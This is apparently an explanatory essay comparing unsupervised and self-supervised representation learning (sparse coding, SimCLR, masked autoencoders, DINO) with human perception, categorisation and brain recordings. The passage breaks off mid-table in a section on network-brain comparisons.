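# How far unsupervised representation learning resembles human perception and meaning-making

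## What is being compared

In unsupervised representation learning, a computer program learns to organise images, video, sound or text without anyone labelling what each item shows. People also learn to see largely without lessons, and researchers have long compared the two. Engineers now look inside such programs for patterns they can describe in ordinary words, and some use these descriptions to judge whether a system is safe. Whether it is reasonable to judge safety this way depends on what the program and the person have in common.

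### Networks, labels and representations

A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by connections. Each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives, and each connection has a weight, which sets how much one unit's number counts in the next unit's sum. A network might be trained on a million photographs of animals. Each photograph enters as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. These numbers pass through layers of units, and the last layer produces an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the program measures how far its answers are from their targets, calculates which small change to each weight would bring them closer, makes those changes and moves on to more photographs.

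In supervised learning, the target is a label that a person gives a photograph, such as "dog" or "heron". In unsupervised learning, any target comes from the photograph itself. For instance, the program might hide part of a zebra and score the network on how well it fills the gap. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and this report treats it as a kind of unsupervised learning.

When the network processes a photograph of a heron, the units in its middle layers produce a pattern of activity, and the later layers work from that pattern alone. This pattern is the network's representation of the photograph. Similarly, a brain's representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image sets off and that later processing uses. A feature is a single unit, or a fixed combination of units (a "direction"), that responds to some property of the input, such as stripes. Photographs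 that produce similar patterns lie close together in the representation, and a group of such photographs is a cluster. A cluster does not necessarily match a kind of animal and may instead consist of pictures taken at dusk.

Researchers train networks without labels partly because labels are expensive and partly because each one carries very little information. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, an essay for the AI company DeepMind, note that a network trained only to name the animal in a picture is likely to ignore everything else in it, even details that would be useful for other tasks. Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, make a rough estimate of how many labels a learner would need. A network the size of a brain has about a hundred trillion adjustable connections and lives for about a billion seconds, so a teacher would have to supply some 100,000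 bits every second to make use of all the connections. Picking one animal out of a thousand conveys about ten bits, so the teacher would need to give ten thousand labels a second. No parent can do that, but the light entering the eye easily carries that much information. The calculation assumes that a learner should use its whole capacity, which a sceptic could reject, and it shows only that labels provide too little information, not that light provides everything a learner needs.

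Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also count as unsupervised learners for the part of their training in which they predict the next word of a text. Graves and Clancy classify them this way, which fits the usual definition because the next word is already in the text and nobody has to annotate anything. But people wrote the text, so a sentence about a heron may well contain a word for herons and an opinion about them, which a photograph does not. If a language model groups herons with storks, it may have picked up the grouping from writers who had already made it. A network trained only on photographs could not have done so, and its successes and failures are a different sort of evidence about what a learner can find unaided.

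### Three things people mean by seeing

On the human side, "seeing" can mean perceiving, categorising or meaning-making. A woman looks out of her kitchen window and sees a brown shape, about knee-high, in front of the hedge. She has perceived an object. When she sees that it is a fox, she puts it in a category, a group of things that she treats as the same kind for some purpose. When she sees that the fox is after the neighbour's hens because somebody has left the coop open, she is making meaning, interpreting the scene in terms of causes, goals and what matters to her and the neighbour. A visitor who had never heard of foxes could perceive the animal just as well but have no category for it, and a child who knows what a fox is may not realise that it is after the hens.

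The boundary between perceiving and sorting is not sharp. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account, vision begins with measurements of local properties such as orientation and colour. A fast, unconscious inference then selects the best "story" to explain the measurements, producing a scene that already contains recognised objects. Conscious thought can examine this result but cannot influence the processing. Optical illusions are the familiar evidence for this, since they persist even in people who know better (Gigerenzer, 2012, *Unconscious Inferences*). The "story" in this account is a guess about surfaces, light and shadow. Writers who say that a network "makes sense of" its input often don't specify whether they mean this kind of story or another.

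### From Helmholtz to the cat unit

The idea of vision as guesswork goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist who completed his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* in 1867. He held that people have to infer where an object is from signs on the retina. *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* (Patton, 2018) explains that this inference takes experience and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example from touch. If you press two fingertips on a table with a grain of sand under each, you conclude that there are two grains. If you pinch one grain between the same fingertips, the sensations may be identical, but you conclude that there is one because you know where your fingers are. Helmholtz called this an unconscious inference because nobody notices drawing the conclusion.

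In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, Helmholtz explained how someone could learn to draw such conclusions without stepping outside the senses to check them. He argued that sensations are "signs, not images" of things. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, but it must recur whenever the same object appears under the same conditions. Regularities in the world will then produce regularities among the signs. If a berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, anyone who eats berries will experience red and sweet together. An unsupervised network relies on the same principle. Helmholtz's learner also has a test that a network given a fixed set of photographs lacks, because he can move. When he shifts his gaze or his hand, his sensations change, and when he moves back, they return. This lets him separate what he caused from what was there anyway.

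Ewald Hering disagreed with Helmholtz. He maintained that the ability to see a single, spatially ordered scene is inborn, and that it may need time to mature but is not learned from experience. Their dispute matters for the modern comparison because anyone who says that people learn to see without a teacher assumes that seeing is learned, which Hering denied for some parts of vision.

A century later, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow restated the empirical side of the argument in terms of information. In *Unsupervised Learning* (1989), he asked how the brain can use the mass of sensory input that arrives without reward or punishment. He answered that it can use the input's redundancy, the extent to which one part of a message is predictable from the rest. For example, animals with whiskers tend to have fur. Barlow argued that a brain can use such averages and correlations to build a model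 of "what usually happens", automatically compare each new message with it, and immediately pick out whatever does not fit. He thought that ordinary, reward-driven learning depends on having such a model first.

Hinton and Sejnowski explained how redundancy in images could lead a network to represent objects. Noses and mouths are highly correlated across images in general, but given that a face is present, knowing where the nose is adds little information about the mouth. A single unit for "face" can therefore account for many correlations at once, so a network trained to model its input economically may form one. At the time, Hinton and Sejnowski could only hope that a network's hidden units would come to represent the natural causes of the data. Most of the recent progress they reported came from models with a single layer of hidden units. One of the more ambitious designs they described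 is called the "Helmholtz machine".

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and Stanford, tried the idea at a larger scale than anyone had before. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabeled frames, each 200 by 200 pixels and taken from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines (16,000 cores). The network's task was to reconstruct each frame from its own internal activity while keeping that activity sparse.

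The team then searched for a unit that responded to cats. They ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 pictures of other things through the network, tried 20 cut-off values on each unit and kept the best score. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly (a second table in the paper gives 74.6%). Always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%, since most of the pictures contained no cat. The researchers chose the unit and cut-off using the same pictures they scored it on, which inflates the score, but probably not by much, because the same search of the network before training found no unit that scored above 66.0%. Training on unlabelled frames had therefore produced a unit that responded preferentially to cat faces. The unit still misclassified about one picture in four, and the researchers needed labelled pictures to find it.

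The best unit for detecting human faces reached 81.7% accuracy. Le and colleagues then removed every training frame in which a standard face detector had found a face, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 72.5%, about what a simple filter achieves with no training. So what the network learned to detect depended heavily on what people had chosen to film and upload.

Le and colleagues were fairly careful about what their results implied for humans. They were interested in "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that respond to one very specific class of thing, and they suggested that a baby could, at least in principle, learn to group faces together simply from having seen many of them. They added that the human visual cortex is about a million times larger than their network. Public accounts took the comparison much further than the finding of a unit that prefers cat faces.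 In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, team members Dean and Ng (2012) invited readers of Google's blog to think of the network as a very small "newborn brain" that spends a week with YouTube. The Los Angeles Times' *Google’s artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* reported Andrew Ng's version, in which an infant who watched nothing but YouTube for a week could not tell you that it had seen a cat but would have the idea of one.

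In a 2019 essay, Graves and Clancy compare unsupervised learning with a toddler exploring on her own, as she does most of the time. They compare supervised learning with a grandmother pointing out ducks to her, and learning from reward with the grandmother applauding when she solves a puzzle. The comparison with unsupervised learning fits in that there is no teacher. It fits less well in that the methods the essay describes, generating pictures and predicting words, involve no exploring, because the data arrive in whatever order the engineers send them. The essay also calls the layers of AlexNet, which run from edges and textures up to wheels and dogs, "remarkably similar" to the stages of processing in the brain. But AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, learned from labels, so it is an example of supervised learning.

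### Five claims

The AlexNet example shows how easily evidence for one kind of resemblance gets attached to another. It helps to write the comparison out as separate claims:

1. Networks and people both learn without a teacher.
2. They come to represent and perceive the same things.
3. They sort the world into the same categories.
4. Those categories mean to the network what they mean to people.
5. People can therefore read a network's features in human terms.

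The claims are listed in the order in which enthusiasts tend to accept them, but a reader can accept any one of them and reject the next.

Two learners can both learn without labels and still learn different things. Suppose that in a collection of images every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. A network can fill in hidden patches rather well by keeping track of sand and grass, and little in its training forces it to separate the animal from the ground. A child who watches a cow walk out of a field and across a road has better evidence that the cow and the grass are separate things. AlexNet suggests that a learner trained with labels may still arrive at representations that resemble the brain's.

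Shared perception does not settle the categories either. A network and a person might agree on every judgement of likeness, including that a dolphin looks more like a shark than like a cow. But if the person is thinking about mammals, she will still group the dolphin with the cow because of facts about its breathing and young that its outline does not reveal. A fisherman worried about his catch might group it with the shark. Both people see the dolphin as the network does, but they group it according to their purposes.

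Two systems can sort things into the same categories even when the categories mean nothing to one of them. Some cat flaps read a microchip under the animal's skin and open only for the household's cats. The flap sorts cats into "ours" and "not ours" exactly as the owner does, but nobody thinks the distinction matters to the flap. A network that sorted photographs of cats without error might have far more going on inside it than a cat flap does, but the sorting alone could not establish that.

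The inference from shared meaning to readable features can also fail, though it looks the safest of all. Other people mean the same thing by "cat" as we do, but no one could discover that a friend was thinking of a cat by recording from a randomly chosen cell in her brain. A network's category might likewise be spread over thousands of units, each of which also helps represent other things, such as kettles and staircases, so that no single unit corresponds to any word. Features can also be readable without shared meaning. A nurse can detect a fever with a thermometer, which has no concept of fever. Similarly, an engineer who finds a feature that rises and falls with the presence of cats may have a usable instrument, whether or not the network has anything we should call a concept. She then needs to know how often the instrument is wrong. The cat unit of 2012 was wrong on about one picture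 in four.

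## How networks learn without labels, and what people still supply

Le and colleagues trained their network on video frames without labeling which ones contained cats, but they did decide that it should reconstruct each frame while keeping most of its units inactive. In every unsupervised method, people make a similar decision when they write the loss, a formula that scores the network's errors. Training lowers this score. Information that helps lower it tends to stay in the representation, and the rest can drop out. Sparse coding, contrastive learning, masked prediction and self-distillation all work without labels, but their losses score quite different things.

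### Sparse coding

Keeping most units quiet is an older idea than the cat unit. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used it to explain why many cells in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to edges of a particular width and angle at a particular spot. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns:

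I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

I is the patch, each φ is a pattern of light and dark the same size as the patch, and each a is the amount of that pattern in the mix. The patterns stay the same from patch to patch, while the amounts change. The program looks for the patterns and amounts that make this cost as small as possible:

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part adds up the squared errors, pixel by pixel, between the patch and its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second part penalises using many patterns at once. The constant λ sets the weight of this second penalty, σ is a scaling constant, and S is a function such as log(1 + x²). Suppose two descriptions of a patch are equally accurate and σ is 1. One uses two patterns in amounts of 1 each, so its S terms add up to log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. The other uses a single pattern in an amount of 1.41, so its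 S term is log 3, or about 1.10. The squared amounts add up to 2 in both cases, but the single pattern has the lower penalty.

For each patch, the program holds the patterns fixed and finds how much of each to use, balancing an accurate reconstruction against using few patterns. After every hundred patches, it changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on about 400,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns turned into short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and width. An edge spans many pixels, so one edge pattern can replace many dots. Principal components analysis, an older method that uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most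 of them do not resemble anything found in the cortex.

The edges came from the photographs. When Olshausen and Field ran the same procedure on artificial images made of scattered dots, it found dots, and when they used images made of wavy gratings, it found gratings. The researchers supplied the preference for using few patterns at a time, having conjectured that natural images have this sort of structure. They also filtered the photographs first, because broad areas of light and dark would otherwise have dominated the error. The resulting code keeps whatever a few patterns can describe and discards faint detail that would need many more. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to look for features inside other networks, do the same. On photographs, however, Olshausen and Field's procedure found only edges, and they left the more complex responses of later visual areas unexplained.

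### Contrastive learning

To get networks to represent objects and not just edges, many engineers stopped training them to reconstruct the picture. Contrastive learning instead trains a network to recognise that two altered views come from the same photograph, by pulling the representations of those views together and pushing the representations of different photographs apart.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a method of this kind called SimCLR. It makes two views of each photograph in a batch, each time cutting out a random piece, enlarging it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, or vector. SimCLR then measures the similarity of every pair of vectors on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they point the same way.

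With two photographs there are four views, so each view has one match and two others to tell it apart from. Suppose a view's similarity is 0.8 to its match and 0.3 and 0.1 to the others. The program divides each similarity by a constant called the temperature, here 0.5, to get 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2. It then raises e to each of these powers, which gives 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, or 8.00 in total. The match's share of the total is 4.95 / 8.00, or about 0.62, which is the probability the program assigns to the right answer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.48.

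The network can lower this loss by making the matching views more alike or the other views less alike. If the similarity to the match rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.41. Giving every view the same vector doesn't help, because each candidate then gets a probability of one third and the loss rises to 1.10. The temperature sets how much small differences in similarity count. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, the original similarities would give the match a probability of 0.99. The task is much harder in practice, because Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 photographs, which leaves as many as 16,382 wrong candidates for each view.

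The loss rewards the network for keeping anything that two views of a photograph share and other photographs lack, whether or not it is an object. Two pieces of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues show that a simple count of the colours is enough to tell photographs apart. They suspected that networks exploit this shortcut, so they distorted the colours to block it.

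They tested the effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. They froze the trained network and used labelled photographs to train a readout, a small procedure that turns a representation into an answer to a specific question, here which category a photograph belongs to. The readout was right 59.6% of the time with weak colour distortion and 63.2% with full distortion. For networks that learned from labels, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.0% to 75.7%. Those networks already learn from the labels that a red car and a blue car belong together, and the engineers supplied something similar without labels by altering the colours.

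Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that a network trained to ignore colour can do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that many common alterations destroy information that people need, such as the colours that distinguish bird species. But "ignoring" is not quite the right word for what happens. Engineers who wanted a network to ignore colour completely could train it on grey photographs, and they generally don't, because colour is useful for many tasks. So the alterations must help for some further reason, possibly by making any single shortcut unreliable.

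### Masked prediction

In masked prediction, the task from the zebra example, a network fills in a hidden part of the input. The language model BERT learned this way, with about 15% of the words in a text hidden. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a much larger share of an image needs to be hidden, because a missing patch of sky looks like the sky next to it, while guessing a missing word often takes some understanding of the sentence.

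Their program divides a photograph into 196 square patches and removes three quarters of them at random. An encoder network turns the remaining 49 patches into a representation. A smaller decoder network then predicts the pixels of the missing patches, and the loss is the average squared error of those predictions. After training, the researchers keep only the encoder. When they hid a smaller share of the patches, readout accuracy on ImageNet fell by up to 19 points from its best value of 73.5%.

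This loss rewards the network for keeping whatever helps to predict pixels, including lighting, colour and texture that contrastive learning tends to discard. Adding colour distortion lowered the readout's accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%, whereas it had helped SimCLR. The squared error also discourages guessing at fine detail. If a hidden patch of fur is equally likely to be light or dark, predicting the grey in between minimises the expected error, so training does little to make the network represent which it was.

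Kaiming He and colleagues write that their model "makes sense of the gestalt of objects and scenes", meaning their overall form. They base this on how the model fills in missing parts of photographs. Its completions differ from the original but look plausible, and a program could not produce them just by extending nearby lines and textures. This supports the claim that the network has learned how visible parts usually go together, which is close to the unconscious guesswork that Helmholtz described but does not involve goals or reasons.

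### Self-distillation

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, the best-known method of self-distillation. DINO trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network. The teacher has the same design as the student and is no better trained at the start. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights.

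For each photograph, the program cuts two large pieces and several small ones, and distorts their colours. The student processes all of the pieces, but the teacher processes only the large ones. For each piece, a network produces a long list of scores that add up to 1. The positions in the list have no names, and training determines what they stand for. The loss measures how far the student's scores for one piece are from the teacher's scores for another piece of the same photograph. For example, the student has to match, from a small piece showing a dog's ear, the scores that the teacher gives to a piece showing most of the dog. The student therefore reduces the loss by keeping what the part reveals about the whole and ignoring position, size and exact colour.

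Unlike the contrastive loss, this one does not push different photographs apart, so both networks could give every photograph the same scores. The student would then match the teacher perfectly without having learned anything. Caron and colleagues prevent this with two adjustments to the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts a running average, which stops any one position from scoring highest for every photograph, but on its own it would push all the scores towards being equal. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between scores, which on its own would let one position score highest every time. Used together, the two effects offset each other and keep the training stable.

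DINO networks process an image as a grid of patches, and their attention weights set how much each patch contributes to the summary of the whole image. In a trained network, the patches with high weights often cover the main object and stop at its edge. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, reports how well these patches match the object's correct outline, measured as the area the two shapes share as a percentage of the total area they cover. DINO scores 45.9, while a network of the same type trained with labels on the same photographs scores 27.3. A network can learn to name a dog from its face alone, but learning to match pieces from all over the dog makes it more likely to represent the rest of the animal.

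The choice of loss also affects which photographs end up close together in a network's representation. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) tested a masked autoencoder and a DINO network, both trained without labels on ImageNet photographs. With a trained readout, the masked autoencoder scored 76.6% and the DINO network 79.2%. The researchers then classified each photograph by a vote among the stored photographs closest to it in the representation. The DINO network scored 78.6%, while the masked autoencoder, a far larger network, scored 49.4%. Both representations contained much of the information about categories, but neighbouring photographs usually belonged to the same category only in DINO's.

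Recent systems combine these methods. DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, both add masked prediction to self-distillation. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that during long training runs the network got better at classifying whole photographs but worse at labelling individual patches. After about 200,000 steps, its representations of patches from the same object became less like one another and more like those of irrelevant patches elsewhere. To correct this, the researchers penalise the network when the similarities between patches depart from those in an earlier version of it. The loss uses no labels, but the team noticed the problem partly by testing the network on pictures that people had labelled pixel by pixel, and they also used labelled tests to choose the remedy.

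### Why data alone do not fix a representation

Two mathematical results count against the idea that, with enough data, these differences would disappear and every learner would find the groups that are really there.

The first is Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem. A simple example has two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. If a property is any way of dividing the birds into those that have it and those that lack it, there are eight properties, including one that all the birds have and one that none has. A and B agree on four of the eight, both having two and both lacking another two. A and C also agree on four, as do B and C. If all properties count equally, the duckling is therefore exactly as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. The same holds for any number of distinguishable things.

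The theorem implies that a learner has to count some properties for more than others before it can call two things alike. No sensible learner would treat "being swan A or the duckling, but not swan B" as equal to "having a long neck". The data alone can't supply this ranking. Long necks and white feathers tend to occur together, and Barlow's redundancy principle would favour properties of this kind, but favouring correlated properties is a preference that the learner brings with it. Somebody or something also first had to choose which properties to measure. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others before it sees the data, such as its architecture or training objective.

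*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss without learning a useful representation, assuming that no altered view could have come from two different photographs. Suppose a network has reached that loss, and its vectors are then shuffled among the photographs, so that both views of a cat receive the vector that used to belong to a truck. The loss does not change, because the two views of each photograph still match and the vectors as a set are as far apart as before. But the cats may now be scattered among the trucks, and a simple readout might do no better than chance. Real networks do far better than this worst case, which must be partly due to overlap between views or to the network's own bias towards giving similar pictures similar vectors, since the loss alone cannot explain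 it.

Many researchers had hoped that an unsupervised network could learn a "disentangled" representation, in which each number tracks one factor that varies from picture to picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without inductive biases.

Suppose each picture shows a disc whose size and brightness vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve. One network has a unit for size and another for brightness. A second network has one unit for size plus brightness and another for size minus brightness, both divided by √2 to keep their spread the same. Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so neither network has lost any information. The second pair also varies independently and follows the same bell curve, so no number of pictures would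 be enough to tell which pair is the real one. Yet enlarging the disc changes one unit in the first network and both units in the second, and a person would find only the first network easy to read. Locatello and colleagues proved that whenever there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many such mixtures fit the data equally well, even if the factors don't follow bell curves.

To check how much this matters in practice, they trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, seven sets of simple pictures and 50 random starting points for each setting. Chance and the settings of the training procedure affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*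 (2020), adds that whether a network counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

The proof covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that the right bias can exploit. Researchers already knew, for instance, that a program can recover independent sources that add together linearly, if the sources do not follow bell curves. Similarly, Olshausen and Field's program recovered the dots and gratings hidden in artificial images because each image contained only a few patterns, which matched the assumption built into its cost function.

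Change over time can also help. Suppose the disc grows while its brightness stays constant. The size-and-brightness network then registers one change and the mixed network registers two, so a learner that prefers to explain each moment with the fewest changes has a reason to choose the first. Locatello and colleagues mention video as a case where such assumptions are reasonable. Helmholtz's learner, who moves his hand and notes what changes, is in an even better position, as is a child who looks around a room. All of these learners still rely on an assumption, but the world may well satisfy it.

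### Human choices in unlabelled data

In many current systems, people supply a good share of the biases a learner needs. Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that researchers have stopped noticing this because they call any method without labels "unsupervised".

Lao first notes that an object in the middle of a picture is usually there because somebody decided it was worth photographing. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly tigers in standard poses near the centre of the frame, and the cups in a search for "cup" often have their handles on the right. Someone else then selects photographs for a collection. ImageNet's creators organised theirs around the entries of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, so they had categories in mind before any network processed a picture. A network that learns from ImageNet without its labels still learns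 from photographs that people chose to fit those labels.

Engineers contribute by choosing how to alter the training images. Many contrastive methods, including SimCLR, flip photographs at random and train the network to treat both versions alike. Flipping a photograph of a cat does no harm because it still shows a cat, but a flipped road sign may direct drivers to turn right instead of left. Lao points out that someone has to decide which changes preserve what matters, and that this depends on the network's purpose.

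Lao's main quantitative evidence comes from the DINO family of models. Their accuracy on ImageNet rises as the number of object-centred training images grows, but falls when the added images are more generic. Lao attributes this to the training objective, which treats two pieces of a picture as views of one thing. This works for a portrait of a dog but much less well for a street, where one piece may show a bus and the other a shop.

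Oquab and colleagues trained the same network on 142 million random web images and on 142 million that a program had selected for their similarity to existing curated collections. Accuracy on ImageNet was 83.3% with the random images and 85.8% with the selected ones. The gap was much wider on photographs of plant and animal species, at 68.0% against 82.3%. The advantage of selected images does not seem to come only from their showing the same kinds of thing as the test, because a network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with the 1,000 test categories removed, still reached 85.3%.

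The network trained on the random images did best on a different kind of test, labelling every pixel of a whole scene. It scored 48.5, against 47.7 for the selected images and 46.6 for the larger ImageNet. So less curated data make a representation worse at recognising the sort of picture that people take of single objects, which is what ImageNet tests, but not worse in general. Because the random images differ from the selected ones in variety and balance as well as framing, these figures cannot show how much of the drop on ImageNet is due to uncentred objects.

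Selection has become more elaborate since then. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used the previous DINO network to group these by appearance and sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion. They then added images that resembled chosen collections, and devoted a tenth of the training steps to ImageNet photographs alone. In a shorter trial, a network trained on this mixture scored 87.0% on species recognition, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw images. Siméoni and colleagues also cite Fan and colleagues (2025), who scaled up a similar network without curation and got promising results on whole-image tasks, so scale may make up for some of the missing selection.

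Labels also influence these methods less directly. Oquab and colleagues note that most researchers in this field checked their methods against ImageNet's labelled test pictures while developing them. A method that learned to represent something else very well, such as weather or mood, would probably have looked like a failure and gone unpublished.

A critic can reply that every learner needs assumptions, as the theorems show, and every engineer has to choose some data and some objective. If that counts as supervision, all learning is supervised and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, and he does not want researchers to give up curated data or redefine the term. He thinks researchers should state their assumptions because they are unavoidable, and because otherwise nobody can tell why a method works or where it will fail. He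 proposes that they publish a short checklist that includes where the images came from, how people filtered them and which changes the network learned to disregard. He also accepts that some useful assumptions owe little to human taste, such as the assumption that objects move separately from their backgrounds.

The critic is right that calling the choice of photographs "supervision" is a stretch. Choosing a well-framed photograph of a heron conveys much less than labeling it "heron", and a parent who holds a toy in front of a baby is also framing an object. Networks therefore learn without a teacher in the sense that nobody gives them the answers, but they find their categories in images that people have selected and framed.

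Lao is more convincing when he warns that researchers may credit a training method with something that came from the pictures. DINO's object outlines are an example. The network trained with labels used the same photographs and produced much poorer outlines, so the photographs alone cannot explain the difference. But both networks trained on ImageNet, where people had framed most of the objects in plain view. Finding out how much the outlines depend on this framing would require retraining DINO on pictures without it, much as Le and colleagues retrained their network without the faces.

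## Whether networks and brains represent things alike

A photograph of a cat produces one pattern of activity in a network and another in a person's brain. If networks and people come to represent the same things, as the second of the five claims says, these patterns should be alike in some respect. But researchers can't compare them directly, because the network's pattern is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, the brain's is a set of measurements from a scanner or an electrode, and no unit in the network corresponds to a particular spot in the brain.

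### Measuring the likeness

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing relations between pictures. Researchers show the same pictures to both systems and calculate how differently each system responds to the two pictures in every pair. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, so identical patterns score 0 and uncorrelated ones score 1. They then check whether the pairs that differ most in the network also differ most in the brain.

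With a cat, a dog and a car there are three pairs:

| Pair | Network | Rank | Brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

The cat and the dog are the closest pair in both systems, but the other two pairs swap ranks. The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. For n pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)). Here it is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

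Other formulas give different scores for the same six numbers. Kendall's tau, which counts how often two pairs come in the same order in both systems, gives 0.33, while an ordinary correlation of the raw values gives 0.95. Scores from studies that used different formulas are therefore not comparable. Three pairs are too few to show anything, since a random ordering would score 0.5 or better half the time. Real studies use more pictures, and 96 pictures make 4,560 pairs.

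RSA also ignores which unit does what. In the disc example, one network has separate units for size and brightness, and the other has units that mix the two. The straight-line distance between any two discs is the same in both networks, so RSA would score the networks as a perfect match. A network could therefore match a brain perfectly by this measure even if none of its units corresponded to anything in the brain or to any word.

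The other common method is linear prediction. Researchers try to predict the response at one place in the brain as a weighted sum of the network's units:

response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + … + b

Each u is the activity of one unit, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a spot in the brain responds to the cat, dog and car with strengths of 5, 4 and 1, and one unit's activities are 2, 1.5 and 0. Doubling the unit's activity and adding 1 reproduces all three responses. If the unit's activity for a truck is 0.5, the predicted brain response is 2, which researchers compare with the measured one. They have to test the weights on new pictures because a network with thousands of units can fit a handful of responses perfectly by chance.

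Brain measurements are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The best score it could reach is called the noise ceiling, which researchers usually estimate from how closely the data agree across people or repeated measurements. If the ceiling is 0.3, a correlation of 0.24 is close to the best possible.

### Labelled and unlabelled networks against the visual cortex

In 2014 the evidence seemed to favour training with labels. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the ventral stream, the brain's main route for recognising objects. Activity in IT groups pictures by kind. It separates animals and people from inanimate things, and groups human faces with animal faces even though they differ widely in shape and colour.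 If a program that knew nothing of categories could reproduce these groups, IT might be a purely visual representation. If only a program trained on categories could do so, IT would seem to represent something about what things are as well as how they look.

The researchers used RSA with Kendall's tau to compare 37 representations from computer models with recordings from cells in two monkeys and fMRI scans of people. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, as an indirect sign of activity. Nine of the 37 representations came from programs that had learned from unlabelled images, and these scored between 0.04 and 0.14 against human IT. The noise ceiling was between 0.26 and 0.48. Combining 27 models that had few or no labels raised the score to 0.17. AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, reached 0.24 in its seventh layer.

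They then tried to improve both AlexNet and the 27 older models. Using 884 other labelled images, they trained readouts to separate living from non-living things, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. They added these readouts to the representations, weighted everything to fit the human brain data, and tested the result on pictures left out of the fit. The score rose to 0.38 with AlexNet, well inside the range of the ceiling, but fell to 0.13 with the older models. The older models therefore seem to have lacked the right features, rather than just giving them too little weight.

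Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that explaining IT might require intensive training with labels. But besides its training with labels, AlexNet was deeper than most of the older models and had learned from far more pictures. Two of the older models had also learned from labels, though on only 884 images, and they scored 0.06 and 0.08, below several of the unsupervised models. Nobody had yet tried a strong model trained without labels.

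Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* that deep contrastive networks predicted neural responses in several ventral areas as well as the best supervised networks or better. Successive layers of the network also corresponded to successive areas of the stream.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, compared networks trained with and without labels, which the 2014 study could not do. Both sets of networks used the AlexNet design and the same ImageNet photographs. One set learned to name the photographs, and the other learned contrastively from five altered views of each. A readout of the networks trained without labels named 37.1% of test photographs correctly, compared with 55.7% for the supervised network.

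For the brain comparison, Konkle and Alvarez used linear prediction to estimate each voxel's response to new pictures, then applied RSA to the predicted patterns. One set of pictures showed eight things, some animate and some not, at five angles each. The other showed 72 everyday inanimate objects. The table gives the percentage of explainable variation (what remains after allowing for noise) that each kind of network accounted for.

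| Brain region | Eight things, unlabelled | Eight things, labelled | Inanimate objects, unlabelled | Inanimate objects, labelled |
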